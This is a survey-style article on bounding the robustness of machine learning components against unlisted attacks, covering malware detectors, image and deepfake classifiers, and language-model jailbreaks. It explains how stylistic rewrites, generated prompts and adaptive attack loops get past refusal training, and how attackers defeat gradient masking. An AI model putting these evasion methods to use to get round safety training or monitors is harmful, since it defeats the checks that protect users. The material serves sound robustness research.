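# Bounding the robustness of machine learning components against attacks that cannot be listed in advance

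## What it means to bound an attacker

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep answering correctly when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Developers build such models into larger systems as components, each with one job, such as reading road signs for a car, screening apps for malware, or blocking forbidden requests to a chatbot. Security auditors test a component by attacking it with the methods they know, but real attackers can study the component and invent new methods, and nobody can list all of these in advance. Bounding an attacker means establishing a limit on what the attacker can achieve that also holds for methods nobody has tried.

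An Android malware detector shows why bounding an attacker is hard. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, to tell malicious apps from harmless ones. They then hardened it against an attack called APG through fifteen rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they ran the attack, added the disguised malware it produced to the training data, and retrained the detector. After that, APG got 7.8% of malware samples past the detector. A second attack, which the team designed and which learns by trial and error what changes to make, got 77.4% past it. Both attacks had full access to the detector and used the same set of permitted changes, and they differed only in how they searched through those changes.

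Suppose an auditor's list included APG but not the newer method, and the auditor set the pass mark at 10%. The detector would pass, and the auditor would have run the test correctly.

### Threat models and perturbation sets

Both attacks are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model to make its output wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes these from data poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and model extraction, which steals information about the model. A bound on evasion does not cover poisoning or extraction.

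Any claim about evasion needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. In the example, the attacker wants malware to pass as harmless while still doing its malicious work. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including the confidence score behind each verdict, and can query it without limit. The attacker can only add "gadgets", self-contained code fragments cut from harmless apps. McFadden and colleagues had 3,143 gadgets that affect at least one of the features this detector uses.

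Full knowledge of this kind is white-box access. With black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a score or just the final label. Many cases fall in between. Auditors use white-box attacks even when no outsider would have that much access because, as NIST explains, the purpose is to test against the worst case. It also matters whether the attack responds to the defence. A static attack is an input prepared without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to defeat it. Both attacks on the random forest searched against the hardened detector itself, so static attack samples do not explain the 7.8%.

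The "can change" part of the threat model fixes the perturbation set $U(x)$, which contains every changed version of an input $x$ that the attacker may submit. For images, researchers commonly use the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount $\varepsilon$. For the Android detector, $U(x)$ contains every app that one can build by adding gadgets to $x$. If no gadgets conflicted with one another, that would be $2^{3143}$ apps, a number with 947 digits. Language models have no comparably tidy set, because a jailbreak (an input that gets the model to do what its developer forbids) can be almost any text.

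How robust a component looks depends heavily on the choice of bound. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, hardened Windows malware detectors against an attack that rewires a program's control flow, and cut its success rate to between 3% and 5%. The detectors convert each program into an image, and an attack that slightly changes every pixel of that image still succeeded 100% of the time. The 100% figure deserves somewhat less weight, because many such pixel changes correspond to no working program. It still supports their conclusion that robustness is a property of a model and a threat together, not of the model alone.

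### The worst case and the worst of k trials

Write $h$ for the detector, $(x,y)$ for an input with its correct label, and $D$ for the distribution from which inputs come. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, define the robust error (they call it robust risk) as

$$R_U(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\sup_{z\in U(x)} \mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y]\,\right].$$

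The indicator $\mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y]$ equals 1 if the detector is wrong about $z$ and 0 if it is right. The supremum over the perturbation set is therefore 1 if the detector is wrong about even one permitted version of $x$, and the expectation averages this over inputs. An attack success rate like the 7.8% above is a similar average, but it includes only malware that the detectors caught before any disguise, and it replaces the supremum with the best result found by one attack.

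That substitution is the heart of the matter. Checking every member of $U(x)$ is in general computationally intractable, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes for image classifiers, so evaluators run attacks. If the list holds attacks $A_1,\dots,A_k$, and $A_i(x)$ is the version of $x$ that attack $i$ submits, then the test measures

$$\hat R_k(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{i\le k} \mathbb{1}[h(A_i(x))\neq y]\,\right] \;\le\; R_U(h).$$

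The inequality holds without any statistical argument because every $A_i(x)$ is a member of $U(x)$, and the worst of a few members cannot be worse than the worst of all of them. Adding another attack to the list can raise the left side but never lower it. The two sides are equal only if, for almost every input that has a weak spot, some attack on the list finds one.

For the random forest, a list with APG alone gives 7.8%. A list with both attacks gives at least 77.4%. The detector did not get worse between the two tests; its worst-case failure rate on those samples was at least 77.4% all along, and it may be anything from there to 100%. (An auditor also works with a finite sample, which adds ordinary sampling error. Testing more apps shrinks that error and does nothing about the inequality.)

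Papers on image classifiers usually report robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust error, so the same test gives an upper bound on accuracy. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that a high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the usual evaluation, a fixed bundle of four attacks called AutoAttack, does not distinguish between them. They assembled bundles from a larger pool of attacks, and under one common measure of distance these matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences. However, they judged the bundles against the best result that any attack in the pool achieved on each input. That result gives a better lower bound on the robust error, but the true error may still be higher by an unknown amount.

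The robust error depends on the choice of $U$, so it can be the wrong quantity to bound. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the error is 0 over the set used in the computation but 1 over the set of interest. Something similar happened in the Android experiments. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors with their own, stronger attack, using only half of the gadgets, and the attack's average success fell to 8.7%. It rose to 91.3% when the attacker could also use the other half. An auditor's list can therefore miss an attacker who searches the agreed set better, or one who makes a change outside that set.

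A low average over inputs also gives little assurance against an attacker who can choose which malware to disguise, because the attacker will start from the easiest sample. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) therefore treats this kind of local worst case as a stand-in for the worst case over all inputs, and as a lower bound on it.

### Attackers defined by their resources

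Cryptographers also face opponents who invent new methods, and they define security without listing attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the convention that a formal security property covers all attackers within some computational limit. The standard limit is polynomial time, meaning that the attacker's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the length of a key. Any algorithm within the limit counts, including those nobody has thought of.

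*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) extends this to classifiers as a game. A challenger trains a model $h$ on random samples and draws a fresh input $x$. The attacker receives $x$, may query $h$, and must return an input $x'$. The attacker wins if $x'$ is a small perturbation of $x$ and $h$ misclassifies it. The model is computationally robust if no attacker in the chosen class wins with probability much above some base value. That class contains every algorithm that runs in polynomial time, instead of the $k$ attacks listed in the audit.

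Showing that a classifier meets such a definition takes a proof, and Garg and colleagues constructed a classification task for which they could give one. Every genuine input carries a digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid. To alter an input undetected, an attacker would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible in polynomial time if the signature scheme is secure. An attacker with unlimited time could find a forgery by exhaustive search, so adversarial inputs exist but are too hard for a limited attacker to find. The task is artificial, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical problems such as image classification allow anything similar. Conversely, they proved that if inputs can be sampled efficiently and limited attackers do substantially worse than unlimited ones, some computational problems must be hard on average. A bound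 of this sort therefore always depends on a hardness assumption.

Hardness assumptions can fail. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards. Like the random forest's weaknesses, these had always existed. The companies wrote in their joint statement that in cryptography "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The reason for believing a hardness assumption is therefore itself a record of failed attacks. Cryptographers still have better evidence than auditors, because many people attack the same few mathematical problems for years, while each new component gets a short audit of its own. NIST describes most machine learning defences as empirical,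 adopted because they appear to work, and warns that new attack techniques may defeat them.

### Four things an auditor might bound

For unlisted attackers, an auditor can try to bound the set of inputs that fool the component, how often it fails, the resources an attack requires, or the harm that results. A bound on one of these does not give a bound on the others.

One way to bound an attacker is to limit the inputs it can use. A formal certificate is a mathematical proof that no input in a stated set changes the component's answer. For one particular malicious app, it would let the auditor claim that no combination of the 3,143 gadgets gets that app past the detector. The claim would hold against APG, the newer attack and any later attack, regardless of computing power, but it would not cover gadgets outside those 3,143. Certificates for images have the same limit. Garg and colleagues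 observe that changes larger than the certified size can still fool a classifier while the picture looks the same to a person.

If $R_{\text{cert}}$ is the share of inputs for which nobody has proved a correct answer throughout $U(x)$, the true robust error lies between the two kinds of evidence:

$$\hat R_k(h) \le R_U(h) \le R_{\text{cert}}(h).$$

The upper end may be very loose, because an input without a certificate may still be safe. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by robustness, omits certified figures because they often underestimate robustness significantly.

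Audit certification, despite the similar name, is an auditor's statement that a component met a standard, and it need not contain any proof. If the standard requires less than 10% success under APG, the random forest gets its certificate. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, stresses that performance on a test set gives only heuristic guarantees and no formal statement about correctness or robustness. Even a small network that reads handwritten digits has $2^{6272}$ possible inputs, so testing them all is infeasible.

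A bound on the failure rate lets the auditor claim, with stated confidence, that at most some share of cases will fail. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds from a count $k$ of the critical points among $N$ training examples, and both bounds approach $k/N$ as $N$ grows. The stated confidence accounts for the risk of an unrepresentative training set, but the result holds for a specified type of attack. Montasser and colleagues define a second error, the probability that $h$ fails against one given attacker, and warn that it may be much higher if that attacker adapts or a different one appears. An auditor could run APG on a million apps and measure the 7.8% figure to several decimal places, but even a correct figure would be of no use once a new attack appeared.

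An auditor would like to claim that any successful attack takes at least a certain number of queries, or a certain amount of computing or skilled labour. Measuring an attack gives only an upper limit on the effort needed, because somebody may later find an easier one. For example, McFadden and colleagues tested an attack with only black-box access to detectors that had no adversarial training. After practice on a similar model, the attack evaded detection for 96.6% of samples, using 3.6 queries per sample on average. A lower limit requires an argument about attacks nobody has run, and that argument has to rest on hardness assumptions or expert judgement. Nasr and colleagues caution that a defence does not have hardness in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

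Damage is the only quantity an auditor can bound without knowing anything about the model's errors. Suppose the detector misses a malicious app, but the phone's operating system prevents each app from reading the others' data. The auditor can then claim that the missed app cannot read the owner's banking data, and this would hold even if the detector failed on every input. The audit must then focus on the operating system, because a single flaw in the separation between apps would invalidate the claim. Berghoff and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that no single protective measure is sufficient and developers must combine measures at several levels, including the ordinary IT system around the model.

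## Why training against known attacks does not protect against new ones

Developers usually respond to a successful attack with adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and correct its mistakes on the altered inputs. The Android malware detector went through fifteen rounds of this, but an attack not used in the training still got 77.4% of samples past it. Other models have gained some protection against attacks they never trained on, and recent experiments give some idea of when this happens.

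### The inner search and the outer update

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal weights, written $\theta$, to lower its loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging altered version of each input. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, state the objective in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in a paper published in 2018:

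$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\delta$ is the change added to the input $x$, and the condition under the "max" limits the change in each pixel to $\varepsilon$.

Training alternates between two steps. In the inner step, the weights stay fixed and a search looks for a damaging $\delta$, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. It then moves every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the harmful direction and pulls back any pixel that has gone further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value:

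$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_t),y))\big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the pulling back. After several repetitions the outer step begins. Now the altered image stays fixed, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. Then the next batch of images comes in, and the search starts again on a slightly different model.

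If the inner search always found the true maximum, a low final loss would mean that no change within $\varepsilon$ raises the loss much on the training images. But PGD may not find the worst change, so a low loss is evidence of robustness inside the set, not a guarantee. It provides no evidence about changes outside the set, such as one that moves a single pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The formula excludes these changes, so the training does nothing to correct the model's mistakes on them.

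The outer step can also lower the loss by making the search for attacks fail, without removing the weakness. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found this in models that read handwritten digits. Training against small changes to every pixel produced a first layer that ignored pixel values below a threshold. The loss was flat below the threshold, so PGD had no gradient to follow, but a larger change to a single pixel could still cross the threshold and fool the model. A model trained against three kinds of pixel change at once seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to about half under attacks that do not use gradients.

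### A classifier that resists one change and fails under another

Tramèr and Boneh also analyse a simple task in which robustness to one kind of change rules out robustness to another. In a numerical example of this task, each input has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and 101 features. The strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the 100 weak features is $0.2y$ plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is a poor predictor of the label, but their sum is a good one because it averages $20y$ with a standard deviation of only 10.

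One linear classifier outputs the sign of $x_0$, and another outputs the sign of the sum of the weak features. A *spread* attack may change every feature by up to 0.4. A *concentrated* attack may change the features by up to 2 in total, and all of that change may be on one feature.

| Accuracy of the classifier | No attack | Spread attack | Concentrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_0$ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
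| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% |

A change of 0.4 cannot flip a strong feature of size 1, but a hundred such changes lower the sum by 40 and move its average from 20 to −20. The concentrated attack moves $x_0$ from 1 to −1 and lowers the sum by at most 2. Adversarial training against the spread attack would favour the first classifier, because the inner search makes the weak features point to the wrong label and the outer step then reduces their weight. The resulting model would be highly robust to the attack used in training and have no robustness to the other.

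Using both kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for every classifier, the error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%. This is because the attacks make positive and negative inputs look exactly alike, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. After the spread attack on a positive input, the weak features average −0.2 and $x_0$ is still positive 95% of the time. The same is true of a negative input after the concentrated attack flips $x_0$. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data are much more complicated, and the conflict need not be so complete in practice.

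The effect was milder on real photographs. An image classifier trained against spread changes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, correctly classified 71.0% of images under spread attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between a spread and a concentrated change for each image. Training on whichever attack did more damage to each image raised that second figure to 61.1%. A model trained only against concentrated attacks scored 66.2% against them, which is the most that training on both could be expected to reach. So one model can cover two known kinds of change fairly well, with some loss of accuracy.

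Training a model against several kinds of attack does not protect it against combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model against small changes spread across the picture and against small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% against an attacker who used either one, and 56.0% against an attacker who combined a weaker version of each. On handwritten digits, the same comparison gave 83.8% and 62.6%. The training had included both kinds of change but never the combination, and each new kind that a developer adds to the list can be combined with all the old ones.

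In 2019, Kang and colleagues studied the same question on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They trained models on one of three kinds of pixel change and attacked them with the others. Tramèr and Boneh report that robustness to one kind did not make these models robust to the others. Researchers have since run similar tests on malware, faked videos and language models, with more mixed results.

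### Stored attacks and fresh ones

The formula requires a new search for attacks every time the weights change. This is practical for images, where one gradient calculation covers every pixel. It is much harder for attacks that must edit a working program, so developers often prepare those in advance and train on the stored results.

Li and colleagues used both methods to train their image-based Windows malware detectors. For PGD, they ran a new search on every batch. For the attack that alters a program's control flow, they ran the search beforehand on the undefended detector and stored the programs that evaded it. Running this attack on the older part of the training data took 17.7 hours for each monthly update of the detector, while PGD training took about one hour in total.

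Stored attacks exploit weaknesses the detector had before training. Training on them may remove those weaknesses and create others that no stored program exposes, but it can still help. When Li and colleagues reran the control-flow attack on a detector trained on stored attacks made from recent malware, its success rate was 5.1%, down from 12.9% on the undefended detector. Adding stored attacks made from older malware lowered the rate to 3.2%, but the detector then caught only 31.3% of undisguised malware, compared with 70.3% originally. As a compromise, McFadden and colleagues reran APG on the Android detector once per round.

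Newly generated attacks stay current, but they still come from one kind of search within one budget. Li and colleagues trained a malware detector against PGD attacks that could change pixels by up to 2 on a scale of 255. PGD then succeeded 3.2% of the time at that strength, but 75.9% of the time when it could change pixels by up to 8. Training at the larger budget cut the latter rate to 12.1%, but the share of undisguised malware that the detector caught fell to 57.5%.

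PGD training gave no reliable protection against the control-flow attack either. Across six PGD-trained detectors, that attack succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the undefended detector. Success rates varied so much from month to month that these averages could conceal a modest benefit or harm. Training on control-flow attacks clearly did not protect against PGD, which still succeeded every time. PGD changes every pixel slightly, while rewiring a program makes large changes to a few parts of the image. The numerical example suggests that protection does not carry over because a detector can learn to discount one kind of change without learning to discount the other.

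### Where protection carried over, and how much

Results for deepfake detectors are more encouraging. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors, which judge whether a face in an image is genuine, on three attacks: PGD, FGSM and FPBA. FGSM takes a single large step along the gradient, where PGD takes several small ones. FPBA also disturbs the image's frequency patterns, which some detectors rely on. In one test, they trained the detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third. The table shows the third attack's average success rate across the five detectors, along with its rates after no adversarial training and after training on just one of the other attacks.

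| Attack left out of training | No adversarial training | Training on one other attack | Training on both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 50.6% (FGSM) or 52.3% (FPBA) | 29.7% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 31.1% (PGD) or 32.1% (FPBA) | 29.7% |
| FPBA | 85.8% | 29.5% (PGD) or 43.4% (FGSM) | 35.7% |

Every kind of training cut the success of an attack it did not include, usually by half or more. Adding a second attack to training made a large difference only when PGD was the attack left out. Against FPBA, training on PGD alone worked better than training on PGD and FGSM together. This may be because Serrano and colleagues kept the total share of attacked images at 20%, so each added attack reduced the number of examples of the others.

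All three attacks have the same limit on how far they can move a pixel, so they search the same perturbation set. That probably makes it easier for protection to carry over, but it cannot be enough, because the two attacks on the Android detector also shared one set. The studies also differ in how they ran the attacks, which may matter more. McFadden and colleagues ran their new attack against the hardened detector itself, whereas Serrano and colleagues used static attacks, building all their test images on undefended detectors and then testing the hardened ones on them.

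Awad and colleagues measured how much a static attack's success depends on the model it was made on. They adversarially trained 36 image classifiers, took ready-made versions of the same designs with only ordinary training, and tested attack images made on some models against others. Adversarially trained models classified 48% of the images correctly when the attacks came from ordinary models, and 13% when they came from other adversarially trained models. The attacks were allowed pixel changes eight times as large as those used in training, so both numbers are lower than they would be under the training limit, but the gap between them remains. An attacker with no access to the target does much better by preparing on any adversarially trained model than on an ordinary one. The deepfake success rates of around 30% are therefore best read as minimums.

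The gains also did not carry over to unfamiliar data. When Serrano and colleagues tested the detectors on a second collection of deepfakes, made by a different face-swapping method, all three left-out attacks succeeded more often against the hardened detectors than against the undefended ones. FPBA, for example, succeeded 64.1% of the time instead of 45.5%.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar styles

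Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the models may still comply when a request takes a form the training did not include. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmful requests from an existing safety test. A language model rewrote them in five styles, including bureaucratic prose, scholastic theology and stream-of-consciousness memoir, while keeping the aim of each request the same. The original and rewritten requests were given to 31 models from the main American, Chinese and European developers, with one attempt per request and no tailoring of the requests to each model.

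The plain requests got a harmful answer 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten ones 55%. Depending on the style of the rewrite, the rate ranged from 36.8% to 64.7%. Someone who saw only the result for plain requests would have thought these models close to safe.

Part of the gap may be due to something other than style, because every rewritten request also gave the model an analytical task. The judging may have widened the gap too. Three of the 31 models also served as the judges, with instructions to mark doubtful answers as harmful, and an answer to a literary exercise is more likely to be doubtful than a flat refusal. But the judges followed the same instructions for the plain requests, and doubtful cases probably don't make up most of a fifty-point difference. A larger limitation is that nobody outside the companies knows which attacks each model had trained on, so this is a test of finished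 products and not an experiment on training.

The attack success rate on rewritten requests varied widely between products, however, from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Some developers' protection evidently carried over to these styles much better than others'. The benchmark cannot show whether this came from broader training data, a different training method or extra filters.

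### Searching inside the model

One response is latent adversarial training, which searches the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt) instead of collecting attack texts. The inner step takes a plainly harmful request and looks for a change to the activations at some layer that makes the model comply. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite that change. The method is appealing because every jailbreak, whatever its wording, has to work by producing some pattern of activations, so a search that covered every pattern that text could produce would cover every jailbreak, including those nobody has written.

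Actual searches cover far less than that. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested several forms of training on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with 100 harmful requests and five attacks. The table shows three of the attacks: text that a program optimises using the model's gradients, many random variations of a request, and natural-sounding prompts that a second model generates to fit a harmful answer. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the five attacks succeeded.

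| Training | Optimised text | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts plus an internal search | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The second row shows both the best transfer and some of the worst. The inner search never used optimised text or random variations, yet both attacks nearly stopped working. But latent training made almost no difference against the generated prompts. Hu and colleagues explain this failure by distinguishing two kinds of weakness. An internal search finds the first kind, which consists of inputs that are close to the training requests and exploit quirks of one particular model. It misses the second kind, which is ordinary language unlike the training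 requests, such as the same question in the past tense or in another language.

The paper's own method, in the last row, adds prompts from a text generator and runs the internal search around each one. The 36% is a large improvement, but the training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the hardest attack in the test, so the 32% in the fourth column is weak evidence of robustness to unlisted attacks. Compliance also fell on a test of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, from 66% for the original model to 44% and 46% for the models in the second and fourth rows. Part of the added robustness may therefore be a greater tendency to refuse.

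Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, keep the search inside the model and make it more varied. Earlier methods find one change to the activations at a time, typically one that makes the model comply directly. Chen and colleagues search for 64 at once. They add each change $v_k$ at an early layer, record the average shift $c_k$ that it causes at a later layer, and choose the changes to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]$. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it satisfies

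$$\|C\|_* \le \sum_k \|c_k\|_2,$$

with equality only when the shifts are all at right angles to one another. Maximising it therefore rewards shifts that are large and that differ from each other. In their tests some changes led the model to answer in code, others in a role-play or another language.

They then tried seven jailbreak methods, scoring the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. On Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, four earlier forms of latent training cut the score for optimised text from 50 to between 4 and 7, but cut the score for requests disguised as programming tasks only from 23 to about 19 or 20. The more varied search cut the two scores to 1.3 and 6.3. The improvement on disguised programming tasks is impressive because the training data contained no such prompts. However, all seven methods date from 2022 to 2024, so none was designed to defeat this training, and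 adaptive attackers have broken other language-model defences that did well against known attacks.

### What kind of variety helps, and whether it can give a bound

The number of attacks in training seems to matter less than how much they differ. Chen and colleagues generated 512 internal changes and found that training on the 64 most dissimilar gave the same robustness as training on all of them, while training on only one gave much less. In the deepfake study, adding FGSM to PGD added little variety, since both follow the same gradient.

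The training attacks also have to work. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and trained one model on the 16 most effective and another on the 16 least effective. When both models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, the first resisted 78% of generated prompts and the second 39%. Training on just one effective prompt per behaviour still gave 46% resistance. Oddly worded prompts that fail add variety to the training set, but the model already refuses them, so they give training nothing to correct.

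None of this bounds the error that an unlisted attack could cause. In the notation of the previous section, training on $k$ attacks can drive the measured error $\hat R_k$ to zero while the true robust error $R_U$ may still be anything from 0 to 1. Leaving one attack out, as Serrano and colleagues did, is a sensible way to guess how the next attack will fare. It isn't a proper statistical estimate, because attackers choose new methods when the existing ones stop working, so future attacks are not random draws from the same source as the listed ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their set of changes is still a finite, local approximation of real jailbreaks.

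Hu and colleagues do prove a bound, and its conditions show what such a result would need. Let $R_{\text{real}}$ be the model's average loss on prompts from real language, each with the worst small internal change added, and let $R_{\text{gen}}$ be the same average on generated prompts. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, then

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{gen}}| \le 2M\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ measures how far the generator's prompts differ from real prompts for the same harmful answer. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of prompts, averaged over harmful answers. The proof uses the fact that changing the distribution by $\tau$ can change the average of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2M\tau$. With $M=1$ and $\tau=0.05$, the average result on real prompts would be within 0.1 of the average on generated prompts.

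Nobody can measure $\tau$, because that would require the real distribution of harmful prompts, which the generator only approximates. Even if $\tau$ were zero, the bound would apply only to the average loss. Suppose a model fails on every prompt of an unusual type that makes up one in a thousand real harmful prompts. That type adds at most $0.001M$ to the average loss, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time.

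## How attackers adapt to a defence

Attackers usually need several attempts to find a weakness. They submit an input, observe how the model responds, and improve the attempts that came closest to succeeding. Researchers have used this method to break most of the defences they examined, first for image classifiers and more recently for language models. Many of those defences had done well against attacks prepared in advance.

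### The adaptive loop

Nasr and colleagues describe these attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores each one by how close it came to success, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next inputs. PGD fits this pattern, using the model's loss as the score and the gradient to choose the next input. When the target is a language model, the inputs are pieces of text, and the attacker may update the method by showing a second model the best attempts so far and asking it for better ones.

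The attack loop depends on how each attempt is scored. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, it can't tell a near miss from a complete failure, and until the first success the search is no better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a critic model read the target's responses and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. A badly chosen score can also mislead the search. In one test, the goal was to make a model answer with a particular phrase, and the attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The team checked its attacks by hand to exclude such false successes.

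A developer can stop the loop by removing the model's weaknesses or by making the score useless to the attacker. If the developer only does the latter, an attacker who finds another way to measure progress can still exploit the weaknesses.

### Gradient masking

Spoiling the gradient that an attack follows is called gradient masking, and it can be very easy to do. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give a hypothetical case. Take an undefended network and round each class score $s$ down to a multiple of some tiny step $\Delta$:

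$$q(s) = \Delta\left\lfloor \frac{s}{\Delta} \right\rfloor.$$

The rounded score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Yet the classifier gives the same answers as before, except where two classes are almost tied, and it makes the same mistakes. The attacker can recover the slope by changing a pixel by a small amount $h$ and comparing the scores before and after:

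$$\left|\frac{q(s(x+h))-q(s(x))}{h}-\frac{s(x+h)-s(x)}{h}\right| < \frac{\Delta}{h}.$$

If $\Delta$ is a millionth and $h$ is a hundredth, the rounding changes the estimated slope by less than 0.0001.

Real defences mask gradients in less obvious ways, often by accident. The digit-reading model whose first layer ignored small pixel values was one example. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three causes and found a way round each.

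| Cause | Effect on the gradient | How the attacker recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding | Zero, missing or wrong | Run the defence unchanged, but calculate the gradient through a smooth approximation of that step |
| Random changes to the input or the network | Different on every run | Average over many runs |
| A very long chain of calculations | Vanishingly small or uncontrollably large | Restate the search in other variables that avoid the chain |

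Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, all presented as robust against white-box attackers but without a formal proof. Seven relied on masking, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on pixel changes that each defence's developers had set. The stronger of the other two, adversarial training, still classified 47% of attacked images correctly.

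Masking often leaves traces, because it makes strong attacks do worse than weak ones. Without masking, an attack that takes one large step should not beat one that takes many small steps, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack. Random sampling should not find errors that a gradient search missed. The success rate should rise as the attacker is allowed to change pixels by more, and it should reach 100% when there is no limit, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture. Athalye and colleagues warned that these checks might not cover every case, but developers began to treat passing all five as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the list cannot serve as a conclusive test.

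### Defences that had already faced adaptive tests

By 2020 nearly all new image defences came with some adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. An adaptive test is meant to attack a defence in a way designed for that defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and broke them all. They needed no new techniques, because the original tests had typically reused an attack built for an earlier defence instead of tailoring one to the new defence.

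One of the thirteen defences was designed to mask gradients. It kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. The developers had reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with this defence, and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training. They had tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with static attacks made on a separate copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps and averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

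The second figure is far below what adversarial training achieves without the extra feature, so the feature weakened that network. Tramèr and colleagues saw similar losses in other combined defences, because training on attacks that fail does little to correct a network's weaknesses.

Another defence left the gradient usable, but attackers had to change the score they were optimising. The defence flagged images whose class scores shifted too much under random noise, and its developers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. This test can detect standard attacks because some produce images that the classifier gets wrong with unusual confidence, and others produce images that it only just gets wrong. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images whose class scores matched those of a genuine picture from another class and stayed stable under noise. The defence flagged none of these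 images, although it still flagged some genuine pictures.

A third defence classified images partly at random and got even unaltered ones wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker needed to do little more than submit the same picture until the defence misclassified it.

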